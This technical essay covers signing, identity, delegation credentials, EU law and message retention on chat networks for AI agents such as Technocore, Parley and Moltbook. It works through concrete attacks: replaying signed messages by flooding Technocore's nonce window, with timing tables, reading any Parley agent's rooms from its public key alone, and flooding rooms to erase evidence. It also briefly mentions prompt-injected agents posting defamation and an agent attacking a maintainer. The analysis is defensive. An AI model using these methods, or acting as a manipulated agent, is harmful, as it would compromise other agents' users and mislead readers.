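A replayed message passes the signature check because the message and its signature are unchanged. Suppose an agent posts "Yes, go ahead" on Monday, and someone who captured the request sends it again on Thursday. If the host accepts it, readers see what appears to be a new approval signed with the agent's key.

In Parley, the turn number prevents this, since each turn can occur only once. A message more than 60 seconds old also fails the time check. Requests to create a room have no turn number, so the host remembers a hash of each one it accepts. According to the specification, this closes the remaining gap, but according to its change notes, the host remembers each hash for only 60 seconds. If an agent's clock is 50 seconds fast, its request passes the time check for 110 seconds. The host would forget the hash after 60 seconds, and a copy sent in the remaining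 50 could create a second room.

Technocore compares the nonce in a new message with the last one that the same key used in that room. To find that last nonce, the host searches only the newest 1 MiB of the room. Once newer messages have pushed the key's last post out of that range, the host can't find the nonce and accepts a replay. Somebody can cause this by flooding the room with 256 messages of 4,096 plain English characters (4,096 bytes) each, which together fill 1 MiB. At the default limit of 30 posts a minute, this takes about eight and a half minutes.

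| Traffic after the captured message | Messages needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 English characters each, from one internet address | 256 | 8.5 minutes |
| The same messages from ten addresses | 256 | 51 seconds |
| 4,096 emoji each, from one address | 64 | 2.1 minutes |
| Ordinary messages of 500 bytes, one a minute | 2,097 | 35 hours |

These figures assume that the host uses the default limit and that nobody else is posting. They leave out the name, time and number stored with each message; including these would lower the counts slightly. The emoji row assumes four bytes per character. Most importantly, the figures assume that the author has not posted since, because any newer post from the same key puts a higher nonce back within the search. The last row shows that an attacker may only need to wait. Technocore also deletes a room, along with its nonces, after seven days without a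 post.

FLOP Labs acknowledges in the README that a flooder can cause this and says the limit is deliberate. The older *agent-chat* manual makes a broader promise, that a signed request works only once until the room drops the original message after about 10 MiB. The same flood would take 85 minutes to reach that size.

The host could avoid the problem by keeping the last nonce of every key in every room. But Technocore stores no records of identities, and since anyone can make new keys for free, such a list could grow without limit. MeshKore's *Agent protocol*, a specification for another agent network, avoids this by having agents sign both a time and a nonce. The host rejects any request whose time is more than 120 seconds off or whose nonce has already been used. It needs to keep a nonce for four minutes at most, because after that a replay would fail the time check.

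Readers can also protect themselves on Technocore by remembering the highest nonce they have seen from each key and ignoring anything that isn't higher.

These rules sometimes cause problems for honest agents. An agent that takes its nonces from a millisecond clock will repeat one if it posts twice within the same millisecond. nonce-sense therefore uses a counter and saves it to disk before each request, so that a crash can't make the client reuse a number. If the connection is lost, the agent doesn't know whether its message arrived, and it may post twice if it signs the text again with a new nonce. 0xWarg2's client never retries by itself and tells the user to check the room before resending.

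### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that somebody signed a particular text with a particular private key, but the signer may not be the usual agent, because anyone who steals the key can make equally valid signatures.

A signature doesn't show which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all. With technocore-kit, a person can type a message in a terminal and sign it with the agent's key in one command.

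A signed statement may also be false. The technocore-py developers note that a signature on an offer of payment shows who made the offer, but not that there is any money behind it. 0xWarg2 similarly warns about signed "contribution proofs", which link a key to a version of some published code. Anyone can sign such a proof for somebody else's work. The proof is better evidence if it is stored with the code, because putting it there required permission to change the code.

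Signatures can still make it easier to hold an author to what it said. An agent called hermes-oracle posts signed forecasts of the highest temperature in each of 48 cities two days ahead, and later signs the outcome of each forecast. It can't deny a forecast that a reader has kept. But the outcomes are also its own statements, so a reader needs weather records to check them. Technocore's times are unsigned, so the reader also relies on the host for evidence that a forecast came before the weather.

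Finally, a manipulated agent still produces valid signatures. A signature on the defamatory message in Shapira and colleagues' study would have given recipients no information about the person who had prompted it.

### Storing a private key

An agent's private key should stay out of the model's context, since the model might repeat it in a public post. According to technocore-py, FLOP Labs left signing out of its official tool server because a tool that took the key as an input would encourage owners to pass it through the model. In the independent clients, separate software reads the key from a file and signs whatever text the model supplies.

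This prevents accidents but offers limited protection against an attacker. An agent that can run commands on its owner's machine may be able to open the key file. An attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need the file, because the agent can use the signing tool.

By default, 0xWarg2's client encrypts the key file with a random passphrase and stores the passphrase in a second file in the same folder. This protects the key if the owner accidentally publishes the key file alone, but not from a program that can read the whole folder. The owner can memorise a passphrase instead, but then has to type it in, which is awkward for an agent that should restart unattended.

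Backups involve a similar trade-off, because each copy of a key could be stolen, but a lost key can't be recovered without one. Moltbook could issue new API keys after its database leak because it kept the accounts. On Technocore the public key is the identity, so nobody can issue a replacement. According to nonce-sense, the key is also meant to serve as the agent's address for an airdrop, a free distribution of crypto tokens, so an owner who loses the key might lose money as well as the agent's identity.

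### Replacing and revoking a key

An owner who still has the old key can use it to sign the new one. Snackabra's *Technical Overview* describes this for a chat service in which a room's owner can replace the room's key. Anyone who trusted the old key can check the signature and then trust the new key. This works well for a routine change, but after a theft both the owner and the thief can sign a new key, and readers cannot tell from the signatures which one is the owner's. If the owner had set up a second key in advance and kept it offline, a signature from that key would identify the owner's new key.

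Parley has no mechanism for *revocation*, which means telling others to stop accepting a key. A stolen key stays valid until the owner makes a new one and tells everyone concerned by some other route. Agents also can't join a Parley room after it is created, so the owner can't bring the new key into an existing conversation. In practice, the room's creator can close it and start another. Rooms expire after 24 hours by default and 30 days at most, which limits how long the damage can last.

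On Technocore, the owner of a stolen key could post a message, signed with that key, declaring it compromised. Readers should believe the message whoever wrote it, because if a thief wrote it, the key is compromised too. But readers may not see it, because rooms drop old messages and almost anyone can overwrite the profile notes in which agents publish their keys. Some rooms have a registered owner who decides which keys may post and can remove a stolen key from the list. If the stolen key is the room owner's, the thief can transfer the room to someone else.

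x0x leaves revocation to each participant, who can mark a contact's key as compromised. This needs no central authority, but everyone who knows the key has to hear about the theft and act on it.

Revocation also raises doubts about older messages. A thief can use a stolen key to sign a message today with yesterday's date. An honest Parley host would reject the message, but someone who receives a copy later can't tell from the signature whether the host checked it. A public log would help by showing which messages existed before the theft.

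### Why Technocore keeps unsigned messages

FLOP Labs has promised never to remove the unsigned option, since agents that can only fetch web pages depend on it. This means an impostor can still post under a familiar nickname, and the main visible sign that the post is unsigned is a "~" in front of the name. The mark helps only if the agent reading the post knows what it means and treats unsigned messages with more caution.

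Two kinds of room require signatures: rooms with a registered owner, and mailboxes, where agents leave messages for a particular recipient. In a mailbox, signatures let the recipient ignore a sender by its key. A persistent spammer can make a new key, so this works better against unwanted senders who want to keep an established identity.

### Nostr, Matrix and the AT Protocol

Larger networks for human users have made different choices about who signs and what the signature covers. On Nostr, a network of independent servers called relays, authors sign each post, including its text and time, with their own key. The post's ID is a hash of the signed content. Authors usually send a post to several relays, so one relay can't hide it from readers who also check the others. But posts aren't linked in a chain, and readers can't be sure they have seen them all. The basic protocol has no way to replace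 a key, so someone whose key is stolen is in much the same position as on Technocore.

Matrix, a network of chat servers, links each message to earlier ones by hash and allows the links to branch, so two people can post at once. A missing message becomes noticeable when a later one refers to it. However, the author's server signs ordinary messages, so readers have to trust it not to write in its users' names, unless those users encrypt their messages with keys on their own devices.

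The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, arranges all of an account's posts in a tree of hashes and signs the top hash. One signature therefore covers the whole collection, and removing a post changes the top hash. The signature doesn't establish the order of posts by different authors. The hosting server normally holds the signing key, so here too the server can post in a user's name. But each account has a permanent identifier separate from the key, and most accounts can use separate recovery keys to replace the signing key. An agent with such an account could keep its identifier after losing its signing key. If somebody misuses one recovery key, the holder of a higher-ranked one has 72 hours to reverse the change.

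## Linking a key to someone who can be held responsible

Even an identifier that survives the loss of its key doesn't identify the person responsible for an agent. Suppose an agent promises a customer a refund and later libels somebody. The signatures show that the same key signed both messages, but neither the customer nor the libelled person can tell from them who runs the agent.

On Moltbook, an owner claims an agent through an X account. This closes part of the gap, but it happens only once and doesn't specify what the agent may do. More thorough proposals use a *delegation credential*, a signed statement in which the owner names the agent's public key, lists what the agent may do and sets an expiry date. A reader can then trace a message to the agent's key, then to the owner's key, and then to whatever evidence ties the owner's key to a person.

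### A credential from issue to revocation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds such credentials on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. With OpenID Connect, an identity provider confirms to other services that somebody holds a particular account. The following invented example applies the paper's design to a public room. Nadia runs an agent that answers questions about bus times in a room called "transit".

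1. Nadia logs in to her identity provider. It issues a signed token that describes her account and, in this example, includes her public key.
2. Her agent's software creates its own key pair. Nadia registers the agent with the provider, which issues a second token containing the agent's public key.
3. On 1 October, Nadia signs the credential, which includes a hash of each token. It lets the agent post up to 20 messages a day in "transit" until 31 October. It also gives a web address where anyone can check whether she has cancelled it.
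4. The agent signs its first message with its own key and sends the credential along with it.

Before publishing the message, the room makes five checks.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The message's signature matches the agent's key in the credential | Somebody else using a copied credential |
| The credential's signature matches Nadia's key | An agent granting itself powers |
| The provider's signatures on both tokens are valid, and the room trusts that provider | An invented owner |
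| The room, the date and the day's message count are within the limits | Use elsewhere, too often or after 31 October |
| The web address shows no cancellation | Use after Nadia has withdrawn the credential |

At 10:00 on 14 October, Nadia finds the agent's private key in a backup that she accidentally made public, and she cancels the credential. A room that checks the web address for every message rejects the next message signed with that key. A room that checks only once an hour might accept a thief's messages until 11:00. If Nadia had never noticed the leak, the credential would still have expired at the end of the month.

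Nadia then creates a new key for the agent and signs a new credential. The room can see that both credentials come from the same owner, so the agent can keep its name and history. A thief who has only the agent's key can't sign a new credential, because that takes Nadia's own key. She should therefore keep her key off the agent's machine. This makes credentials that last only an hour awkward, because although she would hardly need to cancel them, a computer holding her key would have to sign 24 a day.

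An agent may also pass on part of its work, for example by asking a translation agent to post the bus times in Polish. Nadia's agent would sign a second credential for the translator. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, the room would have to check every link in the chain, and no link could grant more permissions than the one before it. Nadia's agent could give the translator five of its 20 daily messages, but not access to a second room.

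The chain proves that Nadia allowed the agent to post in "transit", not that she approved a particular message. A manipulated agent can post an insult there without exceeding its permissions. The room also can't enforce an instruction such as "post only accurate times". South and colleagues recommend limits on specific resources, such as a folder or a database, because ordinary software can check them. A language model could draft these limits from the owner's instructions, and the owner could then correct and approve them. South and colleagues also warn against asking for approval too often, since people start to click "yes" without reading.

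How far the chain reaches depends on what the identity provider has checked. If the provider has only confirmed that Nadia can read an email account, the chain links the key to that account, not to a verified person.

### Which proposals are in use

Many agents use their owners' access. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, traces this to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's airline bookings. OAuth assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes in a single step from one program to one service. An agent that uses it unchanged either presents its owner's token, so the service can't tell the agent from its owner, or relies on an API key with very broad permissions.

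Research on identifiers for AI agents began before there were public chat rooms for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, which would link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan gives an ID to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, much as a registration number identifies a particular Boeing 747. Chan considers IDs most justified where a system can make payments or contact real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and co-authors, includes IDs in a wider infrastructure that also has separate channels for agent traffic. It does not settle when an ID should be traceable to the user.

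Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a working protocol that Google launched in 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation. Each A2A agent has a *card*, a file with its name, abilities and web address, which other agents read to find out how to work with it. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, added the option for the publisher to sign the card. The signature doesn't cover the agent's later messages, and the card doesn't have to name a person.

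*x0x* also publishes its agents' cards in A2A format. On its own signed cards, the agent's ID must be a hash of its public key, so nobody can put a different key under the same ID. The field for a human identity stays empty unless the owner fills it in.

Signed requests let a website identify a bot's operator. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address and signs each request, with the signature covering the name of the intended site and an expiry time. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. The method for signing web requests, RFC 9421, was published as an internet standard in 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group in 2025 to develop rules for bots, and Cloudflare and OpenAI were already using drafts that year. A chat room could use such a signature to recognise a request from OpenAI's agent, but the signature wouldn't identify the customer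 who sent the agent.

The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on the identity of software and AI agents. According to *AI Identity*, the project identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to wider use by companies. Nadia's credential might therefore work in one room and be unreadable in another.

| Proposal | What it identifies | State |
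|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs (Chan) | One instance of an AI system | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | An agent, its owner and its powers | Research proposal |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Every link in a delegation chain | Proposed extension |
| Signed A2A cards | The key behind an agent's description | Deployed protocol, optional signatures |
| Signed bot requests | The operator of a bot | Published signing method; rules for bots in draft in 2025, with early users |
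| NIST's project | Software and AI agents in companies | No standard chain format as of April 2026 |

### Whether readers should know the owner's name

A credential can lead to a public name, a name that somebody keeps confidential, or no name. People disagree about which of these a room should require.

If every agent had to show the name of the person or organisation responsible for it, anyone it harmed would know whom to complain about or sue. The software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post in early 2026 did not have that information. A name would also help readers judge an agent's messages, since praise for a product means less if the agent belongs to the manufacturer.

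Under a pseudonymous scheme, readers see only a key. A trusted organisation knows who owns it and reveals the name only under set conditions, such as a court order. The best argument for this is that readers usually need to know that somebody is answerable, but rarely need to know who. An owner could prove that a verified person runs the agent, without giving a name, by using *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements from which the holder can show selected parts. South and colleagues note that these also avoid relying on OpenID Connect's central provider, which may be able to log which services an agent uses. But OpenID Connect has better-tested software for cancelling tokens, so they expect most systems to combine the two.

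Anonymous posting protects people who would be in danger if they were named, such as an employee reporting wrongdoing or a critic of a repressive government. A name doesn't make a statement true, and a host that never collects names can't leak them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also raises the possibility that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. An attacker who knows who owns an agent also knows whose email they might be able to access through prompt injection.

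A public name does little more than a good pseudonym to prevent Sybil accounts. Prevention depends on how hard it is for one person to get a second identity. Moltbook's claim process relies on X accounts, and one person can easily open a second one. If a provider instead checked passports and gave each person one pseudonym per room, the room could limit the number of agents per owner without knowing any names, though an operator could still pay other people to lend their identities. An anonymous room can't enforce such a limit because nobody can count the owners.

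In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) points out that someone who runs a large group of agents can also deny owning them. An operator who has signed a credential can't easily deny signing it, but one who plans to deny ownership can use stolen keys.

Public names also put owners at risk when keys are stolen. While Moltbook's API keys were exposed, a thief could have posted abuse under an innocent owner's name. With a pseudonym, somebody can investigate before the owner is named. However, a court order to reveal the name can take months and may have no effect on an organisation abroad. The room can block the pseudonym in the meantime. An anonymous room can delete the abuse, but the victim has nobody to pursue.

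Public names expose owners to the most surveillance, because everything an agent posts becomes part of a record about its owner. Using a different pseudonym in each room makes it harder for readers to combine these records, but the organisation that knows who owns each pseudonym becomes a target. Moltbook's exposed database contained almost 35,000 owner email addresses, according to Tran. One remedy would be to split the records between two organisations so that neither could identify an owner alone. Anonymous posting leaves the least information to collect, though a host may still log internet addresses.

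Agents that can only fetch web pages can't use these credentials by themselves. Their owners could run a separate program that signs for them, or the host could give the owner a secret code to include in the web address. But addresses often end up in server logs, where somebody else might find the code. Only anonymous posting lets these agents post without such workarounds. Readers can limit the risk by treating unknown senders differently. *x0x* requires signatures, but its rule for unknown senders would also suit unsigned messages. It delivers messages from unknown senders with a warning label, and only senders the owner has marked as trusted can trigger actions.

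A pseudonym with a reveal rule is probably the best choice for rooms where reputation or the number of supporters matters, as long as users trust whoever keeps the names. This judgement is based on how the designs work, not on experience with them. A public name is easier to justify where an agent makes payments or contacts strangers, which fits Chan's criterion. A low-stakes room can reasonably stay open to anonymous agents, as Technocore does.

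### What the law requires

California's bot law has been in force since 2019. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the *provider* of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

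Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must also disclose the person it acts for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will meet people, the agent has to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. Read literally, the guidelines would rule out a pseudonym that hides the owner from the person the agent is talking to.

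It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the part about the owner. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI, and the guidelines are not binding. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, noted that the word "agent" never appears in the AI Act. The Commission had considered adding provisions on agents through the 2026 amendments but decided against it.

Those amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission describes only one delay to Article 50. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

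Three duties in Article 50 could affect a public room. The *deployer* in the last row is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is purely private.

| Duty | Who has it | When it matters in a public room |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, 50(1) | Provider | An agent exchanges messages with a person |
| Mark generated text for detection by software, 50(2) | Provider | People can see the agent's posts |
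| Label text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, 50(4) | Deployer | A business or other professional owner publishes such text, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

Messages between agents are exempt from marking only if they pass solely between machines and no person sees them. The duty to inform people has a similar exception for background exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach anyone. An invitation-only Parley room whose messages no person reads would probably qualify, but Moltbook would not, because people can read it, even if nearly all of its readers were agents.

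It is less clear whether Article 50(1) applies on Moltbook. The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, and people on Moltbook are officially only spectators. Someone who just reads a post is arguably not interacting with the agent that wrote it. On Technocore, a person can type a message and an agent may answer it, so the duty to inform is much more likely to apply. The Commission also lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers.

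Article 50(1) has an exception for obvious cases, which a provider might claim because everyone in a room for agents already knows that the participants are AI. But the Commission limits the exception to situations with almost no doubt and excludes services that children and other vulnerable people may use. Neither a notice in the terms of service nor a marking that only software can read is enough, so a delegation credential would need to come with a visible label. The Commission sees a use for such credentials and suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store signed statements of an agent's identity and powers.

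These rules place few duties on people who run agents as a hobby. Private users have no deployer duties, although anyone who regularly earns money from an agent counts as professional. Free and open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but separate components need not. A framework such as OpenClaw, which needs an external language model, could arguably count as either a system or a component. An owner who builds an agent for private use might also count as its provider, because the exemption for private use covers only deployers.

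A host that only passes on other people's messages has no duties under Article 50. The European Commission encourages hosts to preserve markings, but their security measures can remove them. Technocore, for example, removes invisible characters, which would destroy a marking made of them. Providers and deployers who break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses.

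## How long a public message lasts and who can read it

Nadia can cancel her agent's credential in minutes, but the messages the agent has already posted stay where they are. People call such messages "permanent" in three senses, and each can hold without the others:

- The host never deletes anything.
- The author can't delete a message, even if the host will drop it eventually.
- Somebody has copied the message to a place that neither the author nor the host controls.

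Technocore's host continually discards old messages, but authors can't remove a message sooner. A forum with a delete button might keep messages for years if nobody deletes them. On either service, copies of a message could remain after the original is gone.

### What different services keep

Retention also varies widely among three more small services. AgentPub is a public chat server with six channels, most of them about cryptocurrency and finance. Nookplot is a messaging network whose agents sign with crypto wallets. Safebot Chat offers encrypted rooms, according to an editor's entry in the Claude Code Plugin Marketplace directory, *Safebot Chat*.

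| Where the message is | When the text disappears | Who can read it until then |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPub | No deletion rule | Anyone |
| Parley room | No deletion rule | Participants, at least on paper |
| Technocore, ordinary room | After about 10 MiB of newer messages, or seven days without a post | Anyone |
| Technocore, 15-minute room | Hidden after 15 minutes, erased some time later | Anyone, then only the host |
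| Nookplot channel | After 100 newer messages | Registered agents |
| Safebot Chat room | After 30 seconds of inactivity | Anyone with the full link |
| IPFS | When the last computer holding it drops it | Anyone with its address |
| Arweave | Never, by design | Anyone |

AgentPub's published list of web requests includes one for fetching a channel's recent messages but none for fetching a single message, so it doesn't support the developer's claim that every message is "a public, indexable artifact" with a web address that agents can cite. The list also has no request for deleting a message. The whole history is stored in one small database behind a free tunnelling address, so a disk failure could erase messages that the host never meant to delete.

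Nookplot's host keeps the last 100 messages of each channel in memory. An agent may post ten messages a minute to a community channel, so ten agents posting at that limit could replace the entire history in one minute. To keep messages longer, Nookplot recommends copying them to IPFS or Arweave. IPFS is a network of computers that find files by a hash of their content, and a file stays available only while at least one of them keeps it. Arweave is a blockchain where the uploader pays once and the operators earn fees for storing the data indefinitely. Nobody can delete a file from Arweave, though a single operator can decline to store it. One subscriber could archive a whole channel this way without asking the others, and because the messages are signed, their senders would find it hard to deny sending them.

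In Safebot Chat, agents encrypt their messages before sending them, and the server passes on the encrypted text without writing it to disk. The key is in the part of the link after the "#", which browsers don't send to the server. A room that vanishes after half a minute suits agents that are online together, but an agent that wakes every thirty minutes would usually find nothing. Participants have to decrypt the messages to read them, and their software may save the decrypted text.

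In Technocore rooms whose names begin with "e-", the host stops showing each message after 15 minutes. FLOP Labs points out that a room about online shopping called "e-commerce" would fall under this rule by accident. The host removes the text from its disk only when it next trims the room's file, which could be days later in a quiet room. FLOP Labs advises anyone who runs the software to "treat the process as eventually-compromised", so an intruder might find text that readers can no longer see.

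### How long a 10 MiB room remembers

An ordinary Technocore room holds about 10 MiB, enough for about 21,000 messages of 500 bytes each. One program posting at the default limit of 30 messages a minute would fill it in 11.7 hours, after which new messages push out the oldest.

A room can also lose history because strangers fill other rooms. If all the rooms together exceed 5 GiB, the host cuts a room to 1 MiB the next time somebody posts in it.

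| Messages of 500 bytes | 10 MiB room | 1 MiB room |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a minute | 11.7 hours | 70 minutes |
| 1 a minute | 14.6 days | 35 hours |
| 1 an hour | 2.4 years | 87 days |
| 1 a day | 57 years | 5.7 years |

The host also stores a name and a time with each message, which makes the real figures slightly lower. A room disappears after seven days without a new message, or after 24 hours if it never got beyond its first message. But one post a day keeps a room open, and its oldest messages could stay readable for as long as the service exists. FLOP Labs calls Technocore "ephemeral by design", which is true of busy and abandoned rooms but not of quiet rooms that stay in use.

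An author who regrets a message could erase it with the same kind of flood that makes a replay possible. Messages full of emoji, sent from one address, would fill the room in 21 minutes. The flood would also erase everybody else's messages, and somebody who wants to destroy evidence can use the same method.

### Why expiry does not undo publication

Anyone who reads a message before it expires can save it, and on Moltbook researchers do this continuously. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyse one such copy in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. They keep adding to it and publish it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. By 6 October it had reached 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments.

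*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks Moltbook for its 50 newest posts every two minutes. In March and April agents typically published 20,421 posts a day, so a post stayed among the newest 50 for about three and a half minutes. Deleting a post ten minutes after publishing it would almost certainly have been too late to keep it out of the archive. The program could collect at most 36,000 posts a day, so it fell behind on busy days such as 9 February, when agents published 371,085.

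*Moltbook's* public API made it easy to make further copies of its posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) comes with a dataset of about 93% of the forum's posts up to late March. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers the forum's first 12 days.

| Copy | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million |
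| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | 2.62 million | 1.21 million |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 27 January to 29 March | about 2.2 million | about 11.3 million |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | 232,497 | 2.20 million |

Other researchers then reuse these copies. *Interaction Theater* (2026) merges three sets that different teams had collected, about 1.17 million posts in total. Removing duplicates left 800,730 posts, so many were in more than one set. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook posts from De Marzo and colleagues' copy with Reddit. An author who wanted a post gone would have to persuade each of these teams, and everyone who had downloaded their files, to delete it.

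Brach and colleagues accept takedown requests. They promise to acknowledge a request within 24 hours and act on it within 30 days, and they remove the post from the next version of the dataset. People who downloaded an earlier version still have the post. Gautam and colleagues describe no takedown procedure, and they released their archive under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it.

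Brach and colleagues also replaced personal details such as phone numbers with placeholders, but they kept each post's ID. Gautam and colleagues' archive includes post IDs and the original wording, so somebody could look up a masked post there and read what the placeholder hides. Brach and colleagues warn that their release is "not guaranteed anonymous".

None of the copies is complete. From June onwards, De Marzo and colleagues collected about 85% of new posts as they appeared. Gautam and colleagues' archive includes at least one comment for only 23.8% of the posts that had received any. A comment may be missing from every public copy, but its author can't check whether someone has kept it in a private one.

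### Who reads a public message

The other agents in a room are usually the first to read a message, and each of them creates another copy. An agent may save a summary in its notes, and if an outside company runs the agent's language model, that company may log the text.

People can read the messages too. Moltbook is open to any visitor, and Technocore has a web page where a person can browse the listed rooms and post in them. Goyal and colleagues treat Moltbook posts as public writing that people can find through a search and that may shape what they believe. FLOP Labs allows search engines to index Technocore's manual but asks them to leave out rooms and notes, a request that a crawler can ignore.

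Researchers read posts in bulk, usually without asking the agents' owners. Gautam and colleagues, who archived posts from Moltbook, did not seek approval from an ethics board because they regard the posts as the work of AI agents, not of human subjects. That premise is doubtful, since people can post on Moltbook by hand. They concede that owners may not have expected or agreed to the archiving. The archive omits which agents follow which, because clusters might point to a shared owner, but its table of agents has a column for the owner's X handle.

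An author has the least control over a public message once a language model has been trained on it, because deleting the message from the dataset would not change that model. Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts and then gave it TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training. The same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4%, so in this model the agents' posts did only slightly more damage than people's posts. The experiment shows that training on copied posts can change a model's answers, but it did not test whether the model could repeat a particular post.

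### Secret addresses and unsigned reads

Some rooms use an unlisted address, rather than accounts or passwords, to limit who can read them. On Technocore, a room whose name begins with "p-" doesn't appear in any list, but anyone who knows its address can read it. FLOP Labs suggests putting 12 random bytes in the name. Nobody will guess these, because trying all 2⁹⁶ possibilities at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

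A leak is much more likely. The address appears in each agent's own transcript and in the access log of any proxy in front of the host, and any participant can pass it on. FLOP Labs acknowledges this and advises agents to encrypt anything the operator shouldn't see. If the address leaks, the participants can't shut out a single reader, so they have to move to a new room. The signature rule for mailbox rooms covers writing but not reading, so a private mailbox also needs an unlisted name.

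Parley's host returns messages only to participants, but this restriction is weaker than it looks. According to the security section of the specification, published with *agent-rooms*, a reader proves membership just by including a participant's public key in the request, without signing anything. Public keys aren't secret, so the design relies on outsiders not knowing the room's ID, which is a long random string.

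The same specification gives that ID away. Suppose Mallory knows Alice's public key and nothing else.

1. Mallory asks the host for a list of "my rooms" and puts Alice's key in the request. This request needs no signature either.
2. The host returns the ID and topic of every room in which Alice is a participant, including rooms whose invitation she has not yet accepted.
3. Mallory requests the messages of one of these rooms, again with Alice's key, and receives the whole conversation in plain text.

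On a host that follows the specification exactly, anyone with an agent's public key can therefore read all of that agent's rooms. Removing the list would not fully solve this, because an outsider needs the author's key and the room's ID to check the signature on a single Parley message, and those two items are also enough to read the entire room. An agent that shares one message as proof of what somebody wrote also gives access to the rest of the conversation.

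The host keeps old posts readable after a room expires, but refuses new ones. The developers list signed read requests as a possible later feature.

### Deletion requests on Nostr and redaction on Matrix

Nostr and Matrix both let an author ask for a message to disappear, but neither can make every server comply.

An author on Nostr can ask for posts to be deleted by signing a request that lists them. Relays that receive the request should stop serving those posts, and apps should hide them. A relay that ignores the request or never receives it keeps serving the posts, and their signatures remain valid. The request is also public, so it draws attention to what the author wanted to hide. It is valid only if signed with the same key as the posts, so a person mentioned in a post can't request its deletion, and neither can an author who has lost the key. Anyone who steals the key can request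 deletion of every post signed with it.

To delete a message's text on Matrix, the author or a moderator sends a *redaction*. Each server then removes the text but keeps the message's sender, time and links to earlier messages. The author's server computed the message's signature and ID from a stripped version in which a hash replaced the text, so removing the text changes neither, and the links survive. A Parley signature covers the text itself, so if a host deleted the text, nobody could check the signature.

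Servers that other people run may ignore a redaction. Synapse, a widely used Matrix server program, keeps the original text of a redacted message in its database for seven days by default.

### The right to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some requests to erase personal data legally binding. Under Article 17, a person can require whoever controls data about them to erase it, for example if the controller no longer needs the data or had no right to use it. An agent's owner has this right, and so does a neighbour whom the agent mentions, but the agent itself does not. The controller normally has one month to respond.

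Both the host of a room and an owner whose agent publishes facts about other people can be controllers under the GDPR. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that the equivalent exemption in the law it replaced did not cover publishing personal data on the open internet. Running an agent as a hobby therefore gives its owner less protection from the GDPR than from the AI Act.

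Article 17 partly covers copies. A controller who made the data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies removed. This applies to research teams too, and De Marzo, Gautam and Brach all work with colleagues at European institutions. The article exempts research only where erasure would make it impossible or seriously impair it, and removing one person's phone number from four million posts would be very unlikely to do either. Another exception protects freedom of expression, which could matter if the person simply dislikes what an agent wrote about them.

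Storage that allows additions but no deletions is harder to reconcile with Article 17. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse in the blockchain guidelines it published for consultation in April 2025. It advises controllers to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection rules, and to store the data elsewhere with only a cryptographic reference on the chain. A controller who made no provision for deletion might have to delete the whole blockchain. By this standard, an agent that archives a room on Arweave creates a compliance problem that its owner may be unable to fix.

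A room could follow the Board's advice by publishing a log of hashes and storing the messages separately. If the host deletes message 41, its hash stays in the log and readers can still verify the rest of the log. But someone could recover a short deleted message from its hash by guessing. If they suspect that it read "Nadia's number is" followed by nine digits, they could hash all billion possibilities and look for a match. The host can prevent this by hashing a long random value together with each message and deleting that value along with the text.

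In a December 2024 opinion, the Board held that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators could in some cases order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully.

OX Security, a security company, reported that Moltbook gave people no way to delete an account and that the forum's privacy contact address did not exist, which would make a legal right to deletion hard to use. The report's count of registered agents shows that it was written before Meta bought Moltbook, so the procedure may have changed since.

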